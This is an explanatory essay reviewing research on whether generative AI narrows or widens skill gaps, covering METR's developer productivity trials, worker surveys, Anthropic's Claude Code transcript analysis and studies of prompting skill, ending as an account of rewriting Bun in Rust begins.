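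The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and strong and weak performers differed in which ones they acted on. Weak performers with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than weak performers without it to report advertising or cutting prices, either of which can lose money if few extra customers come. Strong performers described changes that fitted their own business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and weak businesses may also have had less cash to try the better ideas. Still, the result is hard to explain by differences in prompting. The skill that mattered seems to have been judging the advice, which depends heavily on knowing one's own business.

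*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán, 2024) found a similar pattern among university debaters. In this randomized trial, students could use generative AI to prepare for one-on-one debates, and high-ability students gained significantly more than the others. The trial involved 142 undergraduates over three days, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*. Debaters can prepare with a chatbot, but they can't fully predict the arguments they will have to answer.

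Daniotti and co-authors (2026) studied more than 160,000 developers and found that the productivity gains went mostly to experienced ones, with little evidence of any benefit for people early in their careers. This seems to contradict Cui's conclusion. Cui's team had the advantage of random assignment, while Daniotti's team covered far more people and could observe what they chose to do with the tools. I would trust the experiments more on the effect of giving a developer an assistant, except that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI models.

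Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, compared law students' exam performance with and without GPT-4. Students at the bottom of the class improved greatly with it, while those at the top did worse. Duncan, in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, puts the gain at 45 percent and the drop at 20 percent, among 48 students who sat one exam without AI and then, after training in prompting, another with it. The gap narrowed partly because the best students lost ground. Schwarcz suggested that strong students stopped assessing an issue independently once the AI had framed it (JD Journal, 2023).

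The drop may not be due to AI, because regression to the mean would pull the top students down and the bottom ones up in a second exam anyway. Choi and colleagues, two of whom ran the exam study, later cited it as an example of imperfectly matched treatment and control groups, and described the effect on top students as zero or slightly negative. The bottom students' gains are consistent with the other trials, but the harm to top students is uncertain.

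### A small model of deference

A simple calculation shows how one tool can produce all these results. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. Let *s* be the value of a person's own answer, *A* the value of the AI's answer, and *w* the weight the person gives to the AI. The final answer is worth

*R* = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

Suppose the AI's answer is worth 70 and everyone gives it a weight of 0.8. A novice whose own answer is worth 40 scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64. An expert whose own answer is worth 80 scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72. The novice gains 24 points, the expert loses 8, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 8. The expert has over-relied on the tool, much as Schwarcz thought his best students had.

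More generally, if people give the AI's answer a weight *w*, any gap between them shrinks to 1 − *w* of its old size. In Argentina the gap fell to about a quarter, implying a weight of roughly 0.75. The law students' figure fell to about a quarter for the complaint and about a third for the contract. Nobody measured how much weight these people gave the AI, so the match doesn't prove that they deferred to it in this way, but it does suggest that a weight of 0.8 is not unreasonable. Both education groups in Argentina gained, presumably because GPT-4.1 was better at the task than the average person in either.

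If the expert can choose when to defer to the AI, and every AI answer is worth 70, she ignores them all and stays at 80. The gap is then 16 points, still much less than 40.

The gap between experts and novices widens only if the AI's answers vary in quality. Suppose a quarter of them are worth 90 and the rest 10, for an average of 30. The expert recognizes the good answers and uses only those, raising her average from 80 to 82.5. The novice can't tell good answers from bad, still gives every answer a weight of 0.8, and falls from 40 to 32.

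| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| AI always worth 70, both defer | 64 | 72 | 8 |
| AI always worth 70, expert chooses | 64 | 80 | 16 |
| Uneven AI, expert chooses | 32 | 82.5 | 50.5 |
| Uneven AI, both choose | 52.5 | 82.5 | 30 |

The fourth row resembles the result in Kenya, where weak performers lost and strong ones may have gained. In the last row, a novice who could pick out the good answers would gain 12.5 points, five times as much as the expert. Someone who always chooses correctly gains *A* − *s* when the AI is better and nothing when it is worse, and that gain is never smaller for a weaker person facing the same answers. So in this model, the gap widens because the novice judges the AI's answers poorly, not because the novice is less skilled at the task. But low skill and poor judgment usually go together, because people judge an answer with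 much the same knowledge they would need to write it.

*A* often differs between users, although the model treats it as constant. Choi and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 working alone performed like a mediocre law student with basic prompts, but with the best prompts it beat the average student who had AI help. Suppose our expert's prompts produce answers worth 90, while the novice's still produce answers worth 70. If both give those answers a weight of 0.8, the expert scores 88 and the novice 64. Tool skill can therefore preserve part of an expert's advantage even when everyone defers heavily to the AI.

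### Jobs with more than one task

Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, explain the conflicting results differently. In their model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to the AI only if it is better at that task than they are, so no one over-relies on it. The gap between novices and experts can still widen, because the AI may do one part of the job and leave people to do the rest.

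The simplest version has two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of a worker's skills at them, so being good at one makes skill at the other more valuable. A novice with a skill of 40 at both tasks produces 40, and an expert with a skill of 80 at both produces 80. A tool then becomes available that can do only the first task.

- At a quality of 70, only the novice uses it. The novice's output rises to about 53, and the gap falls from 40 to 27.
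- At 80, the tool matches the expert. The novice reaches 57, and the gap is at its smallest, about 23.
- At 250, both use it. The novice produces 100, the expert about 141, and the gap is back up to 41.

So the gap narrows as the tool approaches the expert's level, then grows once the tool passes it, because the expert's better work on the second task now multiplies a much larger number. The gap grows again only if it is measured as a difference, as Benzell and Myers do. Measured as a ratio, the expert's output falls from twice the novice's to 1.41 times and stays there however good the tool becomes.

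It also matters whether the same people are good at both tasks. If the more productive of two doctors is brilliant at diagnosis but slow at writing notes, and the other is the reverse, a tool that writes notes will help the more productive doctor first and widen the gap from the start. Among 1,618 American workers, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. This fits the results of the ten experiments they list, seven of which found that AI reduced inequality and three that it increased it. Within a single firm, the correlation may be lower or even negative, because employers who hire people of similar overall ability end up with staff who have different strengths.

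Roldán's debaters fit this model reasonably well. AI can help everyone with research, and live argument then decides the debate. Experienced programmers might gain more for a similar reason, if the tool writes the code and they are better at deciding what to build. But the model can't explain why Kenya's weak performers ended up worse off, because it assumes people use a tool only when it does better than they would. Benzell and Myers acknowledge this, and they also leave out differences in people's ability to use the tool. Their model is about which tasks the AI takes over, while the deference model is about whether people know when to trust it.

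The date of an experiment matters under either explanation. Noy and Zhang's participants used GPT-3.5, the Kenyan owners and the law students used GPT-4, and the Argentines used GPT-4.1. In October 2025, Benzell and Myers thought many of these tools were better than the worst workers but not the best, and their model predicts that the gap between workers narrows in that range. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably started to grow on more tasks. Better models should also give fewer bad answers, which would protect people who can't recognize them.

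Even if AI permanently narrowed the gap between novices and experts on one task, that would not mean their careers became more equal. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that the experiments give everyone the same work, while juniors and seniors in a real firm mostly do different work. With GPT-4, a junior lawyer may draft a contract almost as well as a partner. But the partner may spend most of the week with clients, and may conclude that the firm now needs fewer juniors.

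## Why did AI slow experienced programmers in 2025, and is that still true?

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers could use AI for about half of their tasks, and those tasks took 19 percent longer. The result applies to the models of that time, though people still cite it as proof that AI slows experts down. The same programmers probably now work faster with AI, but nobody has a good estimate of how much faster. The trial is still worth studying because METR collected unusually detailed evidence on why the programmers lost time and why they didn't notice.

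### How the trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After that, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on the task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they wanted, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, and used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually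 recorded their screens while they worked. They then submitted the code for review, typically by another contributor, made the changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long they had spent.

Many earlier studies, including the field experiments by Cui and co-authors, counted output instead of timing tasks. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance if developers start splitting their work into smaller pieces. METR's developers had to define their tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI.

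The measure was the change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive *S* means that AI made the work slower. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the raw averages gave an *S* of 34 percent. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

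log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate for the task without AI. *S* is then *e*ᵇ − 1. The fitted *b* was about 0.17, which gives the 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, so the interval says little about how another 16 developers would have done.

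METR also gave everyone a short live lesson in Cursor and checked that they could prompt it, accept its changes and undo them. The trial therefore compares work done with AI after training (*Y*ₐₜ) with work done without AI (*Y*₀), and can't show whether the lesson helped.

### The developers thought they were faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After many hours of using the tools on their own code, they thought AI had saved them 20 percent, which was wrong by about 39 percentage points. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result, who expected savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

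The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect the total time.

The screen recordings offer a possible reason. Becker and colleagues labeled developers' activities in 143 hours of video and analyzed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. The share of time with nothing happening on the screen also rose somewhat. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort". People may judge their speed partly by effort, so easier work could seem faster, but the trial didn't test this.

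Another participant wrote afterwards that getting the agent to do everything had become a kind of game, which made repetitive jobs more enjoyable but probably not faster. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they misjudged their speed, and some people may reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring.

### What slowed them down

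Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't decide about the other ten. They warn that the results are suggestive at best, because most of these checks divide 246 tasks into small groups.

Over-optimism is the explanation with the widest implications. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who always judged correctly when it would help should have lost no time. Yet developers used it in about 84 percent of the recorded tasks that allowed it. They seem to have failed at choosing the task, the first of the four parts of tool skill, which is a mistake the workers in Benzell and Myers's model never make.

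The developers also knew their projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed them more on the kinds of task where they rated themselves highly experienced, and on tasks they could do largely from memory. AI was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. But a developer who maintains a very specialized part of a project said the agent had no chance of doing better there.

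The other three likely causes are that the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked information that the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and wrote the code alone. Another explained that a certain line had to stay because older software depended on it, information that was not available to the model.

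The participant who enjoyed the repetitive jobs had similar trouble. The agent ignored conventions that it could have copied from neighboring files, so the participant had to check its work constantly. After several revisions of the prompt, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then make serious mistakes. It recovered only when the participant started a new session with the same prompt.

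No single activity took enough time to explain the slowdown. In the recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of developers' time on tasks with AI, and waiting for it took about 4 percent.

Some of the more obvious objections are weak. Developers mostly used the leading models of the day. The researchers found them using AI when they shouldn't have in only 3 of 54 recordings. Misreported hours don't explain the result either, because the slowdown on the same tasks was 25 percent when measured by the length of the recordings and 24 percent when measured by the developers' own reports.

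It is less clear whether developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more code relative to the forecast length of the task, although that difference could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, so was part of the 19 percent extra time. But the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

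### The dispute over Cursor

Willison suspected that the slowdown mostly reflected inexperience with AI tools. He thought learning to work faster with AI was much harder than most people expect. Nine of the 16 developers had never used Cursor. A quarter of the participants got faster with AI, and one of the best results came from a developer with more Cursor experience than almost anyone else in the trial.

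Becker and colleagues looked for a learning curve in several ways. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made little difference. The researchers also sorted tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor by then, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond that, AI appeared to cut task time by about 25 percent.

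All the data on developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience came from one person. After the paper came out, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the group moved the estimate from a 25 percent time saving to roughly zero.

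Even without that correction, one developer's tasks would have been weak evidence. The average developer completed about 15, a sixteenth of the total. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an estimate for one developer is about four times as uncertain as the estimate for all 16. If this developer's times varied as much as everyone else's, a measured saving of 25 percent could reflect a true effect anywhere from 60 percent less time to 40 percent more. Someone who had already spent that long with a new editor may also have differed from the others in ways besides practice.

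The trial is therefore modest evidence that a few dozen hours of practice don't remove the slowdown, but it can't show what several hundred hours would do. Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, conceded this in a reply that Willison published, but he had other objections to the learning-curve theory. Some earlier trials had found that AI sped up programmers who had no more experience with their tools, so inexperience doesn't explain why METR's result was different. Before the results were known, most outside reviewers who raised experience at all had worried about prompting, and more than 90 percent of the developers had reasonable practice in that. The reviewers thought Cursor was easy to pick up for anyone who knew VS Code, the popular editor it is based on.

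Rush also pointed out that comparisons with highly experienced AI users might be misleading, because someone who has relied on AI for years may have become slower without it. AI would then appear to save that person a lot of time even if they worked no faster with it than a newcomer.

Willison accepted that no single factor was likely to explain the result, but this time he favored the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects as an explanation over their inexperience with the tool.

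The participant quoted earlier had barely used coding agents before the trial but doubted that this mattered much, because METR's lesson and some reading had seemed like plenty. A beginner may not know what there is left to learn, though. The participant thought developers could get more from the tools by writing standing instructions for them, but with only nine AI tasks to do, the preparation hadn't seemed worthwhile. The participant saw more promise in running many agents at once and reviewing one agent's work while the others carried on.

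### The follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and younger than those in the first trial. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

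| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time, but METR (2026) wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently because it misread this wording. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warned about posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

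The evidence that something changed after early 2025 is a little stronger. Tasks with AI took an estimated 1.19 times as long as tasks without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, so their relative time fell by about 31 percent. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that fall runs from roughly 5 to 50 percent. The calculation is rough because six of the original developers did not take part again, and those who returned may have been a different sort of user.

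METR distrusts the data mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

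Withholding even a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is zero.

Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers did something else while an agent was running, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those. Others said that the quality of the finished code differed with and without AI.

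METR thinks the estimates probably understate how much time AI saved these developers. It says AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), estimates how much the missing tasks might matter. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by about 6 percent. The reduction was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half would have resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20 percent. TFD chose assumptions that favor a large effect and doesn't offer this figure as a best guess. The true reduction could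 still be larger, because AI may have saved more time on the tasks developers withheld than on any they submitted.

### What technical workers report

Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

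AI can increase speed and value by different amounts because it changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard far faster than before, even though the project hardly needs one. That counts as a large gain in speed but adds little value.

Working three times as fast means taking 67 percent less time, compared with 18 percent less in the better of the two follow-up results. Part of the difference may be real, since the trial missed many of the tasks that suited AI best. But there is good reason to discount the survey. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first group of developers believed something similar at the time. They thought AI saved them 20 percent of their time, which equals working 1.25 times as fast, but measurements showed that it slowed them down. The comparison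 is loose, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but it makes the more recent answers harder to trust.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, and may have corrected or overcorrected for the bias their organization had discovered. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample may also be skewed, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

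### Measurements since then

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison between working with and without AI. METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research reports, included no such trial as of mid-November 2026. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study METR published at the end of that month, instead randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

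METR set the task, so participants could not hold back work that suited AI. But everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so the 1.8 figure measures the advantage of one model over another and can't be compared with the 19 percent slowdown from 2025. The result still suggests that any estimate of AI's effect on programmers will go out of date quickly.

Another approach doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven METR technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true gains were substantially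 lower. Some of the tasks were probably ones that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

Data from ordinary companies also point away from a general slowdown. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms, and estimated AI's effect using differences in when firms adopted it. It found that both coding assistants and agents increased coding productivity. Because firms chose when to adopt, this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but it covers far more people than METR could recruit.

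The gains shrank before they reached the finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviews of new code took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* describes a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, using data from Faros AI, a company that analyzes engineering work. Review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual developers' gains. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, so someone still has to catch what the tests miss. Both of METR's trials timed the developer doing the task but not the reviewer, so a repeat with today's agents could miss added review time.

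## What do skilled users do differently?

METR's first trial had too few developers to show how the quarter who got faster with AI differed from the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. No researcher read the transcripts. The model looked at how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an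 expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches the case it mishandles.

The model also judged whether users had done what they set out to do. The strictest measure, verified success, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, code saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | Higher-rated users |
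|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

A session was "in trouble" if it showed evidence such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Most of the improvement is from novice to intermediate, and experts do only slightly better than intermediates. A working grasp of the problem seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

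Skilled users also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led Claude to take about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. But experts bring different tasks. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value and several other factors, Anthropic found only 9 percent more actions for each step up the scale. That compounds to about 41 percent over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140 percent before the adjustment.

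### Rating the user and the result from one transcript

The success rates in the table are adjusted too. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else. This largely addresses the concern that experts simply pick easier or better-suited tasks, but it can't correct for any bias from rating expertise and success using the same text.

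An invented example shows how this could make expertise appear linked to success when it isn't. Suppose two groups of 100 users both succeed half the time. People in the first group habitually ask Claude to run the tests, so 30 of their 50 successes leave hard evidence. People in the second group don't, so only 15 of their 50 successes leave such evidence. The rater will probably score the first group as more expert, because its scores depend partly on what users ask Claude to verify. The verified success rate will then be 30 percent for the "experts" and 15 percent for the "novices", about the gap Anthropic found, although both groups succeeded equally often.

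This can't be the whole explanation, because novices also trail by 14 or 15 points on partial success, which requires no hard evidence. But a general impression of the session could affect that measure too. The same user looks more like a novice when a session goes badly and Claude ends up explaining the errors than when it goes smoothly. Some bias may also make experts look less successful than they were, because correcting Claude raises a user's expertise rating, while pushing back on its output counts as evidence of failure.

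Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code. That supports the labels for the type of work but is little evidence for the expertise ratings. A stronger reference model also agreed with the labels in most sessions, though two models reading the same transcript could easily make the same mistake. It would be more convincing to rate users on their first message alone, before Claude had done anything, or on their other sessions.

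The abandonment figures could include users who hadn't given up but had opened a new conversation, as Willison advises when one has gone bad. Anthropic also can't see what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code.

If the link between expertise and success is real, it could reflect domain expertise, as Anthropic argues, skill with the tool, or both. Framing instructions precisely and asking for the right checks are also parts of tool skill, so the rating doesn't separate the accountant's skill at accounting from skill at briefing an agent. The listed controls also don't include how long someone had been using Claude Code, and months of use might make anyone's instructions more precise.

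### Programmers and other professionals

Training in programming made little difference. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 30 percent of sessions, compared with 26 percent for everyone else whose occupation the model could infer. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34 and 29 percent. In those same sessions, 89 percent of software workers and 88 percent of the others reached at least partial success.

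Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success. They may be better at delegating, or they may just be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

These figures show that people outside software can finish the programming tasks they choose to attempt about as often as programmers finish theirs. That doesn't mean a lawyer can do a software engineer's job, because an engineer probably chooses harder programming problems than a lawyer who wants a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts. Lawyers who use coding agents are also unusual among lawyers.

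### Students with and without AI Interaction Competence

A cleaner approach is to measure knowledge of the subject and skill with the tool separately, then see which one predicts the gain from AI. Anand and Idan did this with the 179 students in their ChatGPT trial. They define AI Interaction Competence as the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine the exchange over several rounds. Students who scored higher on it gained more from ChatGPT. Grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not predict who gained.

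The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if no real effect existed, and researchers conventionally take values below 0.05 seriously. The value was below 0.05 for competence, 0.59 for grades and 0.2 for prior knowledge. In a sample this small, prior knowledge could matter and still produce a value of 0.2. Anand and Idan noticed that students who started with very little knowledge seemed to get no clear extra benefit from ChatGPT. Perhaps these students didn't know what to ask, or couldn't tell when an explanation was incomplete. In a further analysis, students who knew less at the start gained more from ChatGPT than the others, but only if their competence was high.

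A bigger problem is that Anand and Idan give conflicting accounts of how they measured competence. When they describe the survey students filled in before the experiment, they list competence among the things students assessed for themselves. In their results, they write that they inferred it from behavior and never asked students to assess it. Their methods section describes no task from which they could have inferred it.

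If students rated their own competence with AI, a high score could reflect confidence or long familiarity with ChatGPT. If the researchers inferred competence from how students worked during the trial, students without ChatGPT had no chance to show any, and others may have looked competent because they were learning a lot. Until Anand and Idan clarify how they measured competence, their result is a good reason to run a better test, but it can't establish that skill with AI matters more than knowledge.

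The students were studying language models, so whatever they learned about the subject taught them about the tool too, which also makes the two kinds of knowledge harder to separate.

The researchers also gave a conceptual map to some of the novices with ChatGPT, listing the essential topics and a sensible order for studying them. They assigned the map at random, so this comparison doesn't depend on the measure of competence. Students with the map averaged 0.45 on the final exam, compared with 0.38 for novices who had only ChatGPT, but the evidence for a benefit is weak (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10). Their scores were also less spread out, with an SD of 0.14 instead of 0.22. Making other novices study for four hours a day instead of three had no detectable effect, and they averaged 0.37.

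The map appeared to help students with low competence most, though the evidence is similarly weak and the same doubts apply to how competence was measured. If that is right, an expert can write down what is worth asking about, and a beginner with that list needs less skill to get useful results from the tool.

### What better collaborators put in their prompts

Riedl and Weidmann distinguish more reliably between ability with AI and ability alone, because they scored people's answers in both conditions. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34 across the whole sample, but most people answered just three questions alone, so the 0.64 correlation in the better-measured group is probably more accurate.

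Being good at the questions still helped people who had AI, but only about half as much. Suppose that, working alone, a weaker person has a 50 percent chance of getting a question right and a stronger one has 73 percent. With AI, the same difference in solo ability would raise a 50 percent chance to only about 61 percent, by Riedl and Weidmann's estimates. Skill at working with the AI had a large effect of its own, and it helped most on questions that the AI tended to get right. A good part of that skill must therefore be getting a correct answer out of the model and accepting it, and correcting the AI's mistakes can't be the main part.

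Riedl and Weidmann think skilled users differ partly in perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. In human teams, this ability predicts how well people work together. With an AI, it means considering what information the model already has and what it can do, then writing the prompt accordingly. For example, an office manager might attach last year's amendment letter because the model wouldn't otherwise have it, and a patient might mention an old diagnosis that a doctor would have found in the file.

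Language models scored the participants' prompts for signs of perspective-taking. People who showed more of it did better when working with AI, but not detectably better when working alone. They also got better replies from the AI, whereas people who were good at the questions did not. When someone's prompt for a particular question showed more perspective-taking than usual, the reply was also better than usual. A fixed trait such as intelligence or years of experience can't explain that last result, because it doesn't change from one question to the next.

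A score based on prompts raises the same worry as Anthropic's rating, but Riedl and Weidmann partly addressed it. When they tested whether a person's general tendency predicted the quality of a reply, they measured that tendency from the person's prompts on all the other questions. They also adjusted for prompt length, number of messages and spelling.

But a clear prompt may simply get a better reply, whatever its author was thinking about. Human judges also found perspective-taking hard to recognize. The reliability of a single rater was 0.13, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimated range for how much more perspective-taking helped with AI than without it was 0.02 to 1.26, which only just excludes zero. The questions were also multiple-choice, and anyone could paste them into the chat. Knowing the subject might improve the prompt much more in a job where the user has to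 work out what the question is. In the Argentine experiment, for example, more educated people gave the AI somewhat more detailed guidance.

### Do good planners get more creative results?

Skilled users may also be more in the habit of monitoring their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 employees of a Chinese technology consulting firm to have a ChatGPT account or not. After about a week, supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated the employees' creativity on a five-point scale, giving those with ChatGPT an average of 4.14 and the others 3.05. The experiment took place in August 2023, with an early model.

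Employees also reported how often they used certain thinking strategies, such as keeping track of how well their approach was working. The paper's own figures don't support the claim in Dolan (2026), *AI boosts worker creativity only if they use specific thinking strategies*, that the tool increases creative output only for people who use these strategies.

Sun and colleagues proposed that ChatGPT makes people more creative by giving them useful information and more chance to switch tasks or take a mental break, and that good thinking strategies help people get more of these resources. The data fit the claim about strategies. Access to ChatGPT raised self-reported resources by 1.01 points on a five-point scale among employees who reported using the strategies a lot, compared with 0.26 points among those who reported using them little.

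But judging by the supervisors' ratings, people who monitored their thinking gained no more creativity from ChatGPT than people who didn't, even though they gained more resources. For each extra point on the strategies scale, access to ChatGPT raised resources by a further 0.62 points, and each point of resources was associated with 0.23 points of creativity. Multiplying the two gives an extra creativity gain of about 0.14. The estimate for any influence of strategies that doesn't pass through resources was −0.17, which brings the total to about −0.03.

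Two outside raters also scored each employee's written answer to a question about privacy at work. ChatGPT raised novelty scores more for employees who reported using the strategies. Much of that difference arose because, among employees without ChatGPT, those who reported more strategies unexpectedly got lower novelty scores. Sun and colleagues asked about strategies only at the end of the week, when using ChatGPT could have influenced the answers. The experiment is decent evidence that ChatGPT raised creativity ratings at this firm, but weak evidence about which employees it helped most.

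### One expert and 64 agents

None of these studies follows a highly skilled user's work from beginning to end. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a user's work in unusual detail, but it is an anecdote, and Jarred Sumner isn't a neutral witness. He works at Anthropic, which had bought his project, and he used a pre-release version of its Fable 5 model.

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically, but switching to it meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig. In May 2026 Sumner set aside a week to see whether Claude could do the translation, though he expected the attempt to fail. Eleven days after he began, he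 merged the finished translation into the project.

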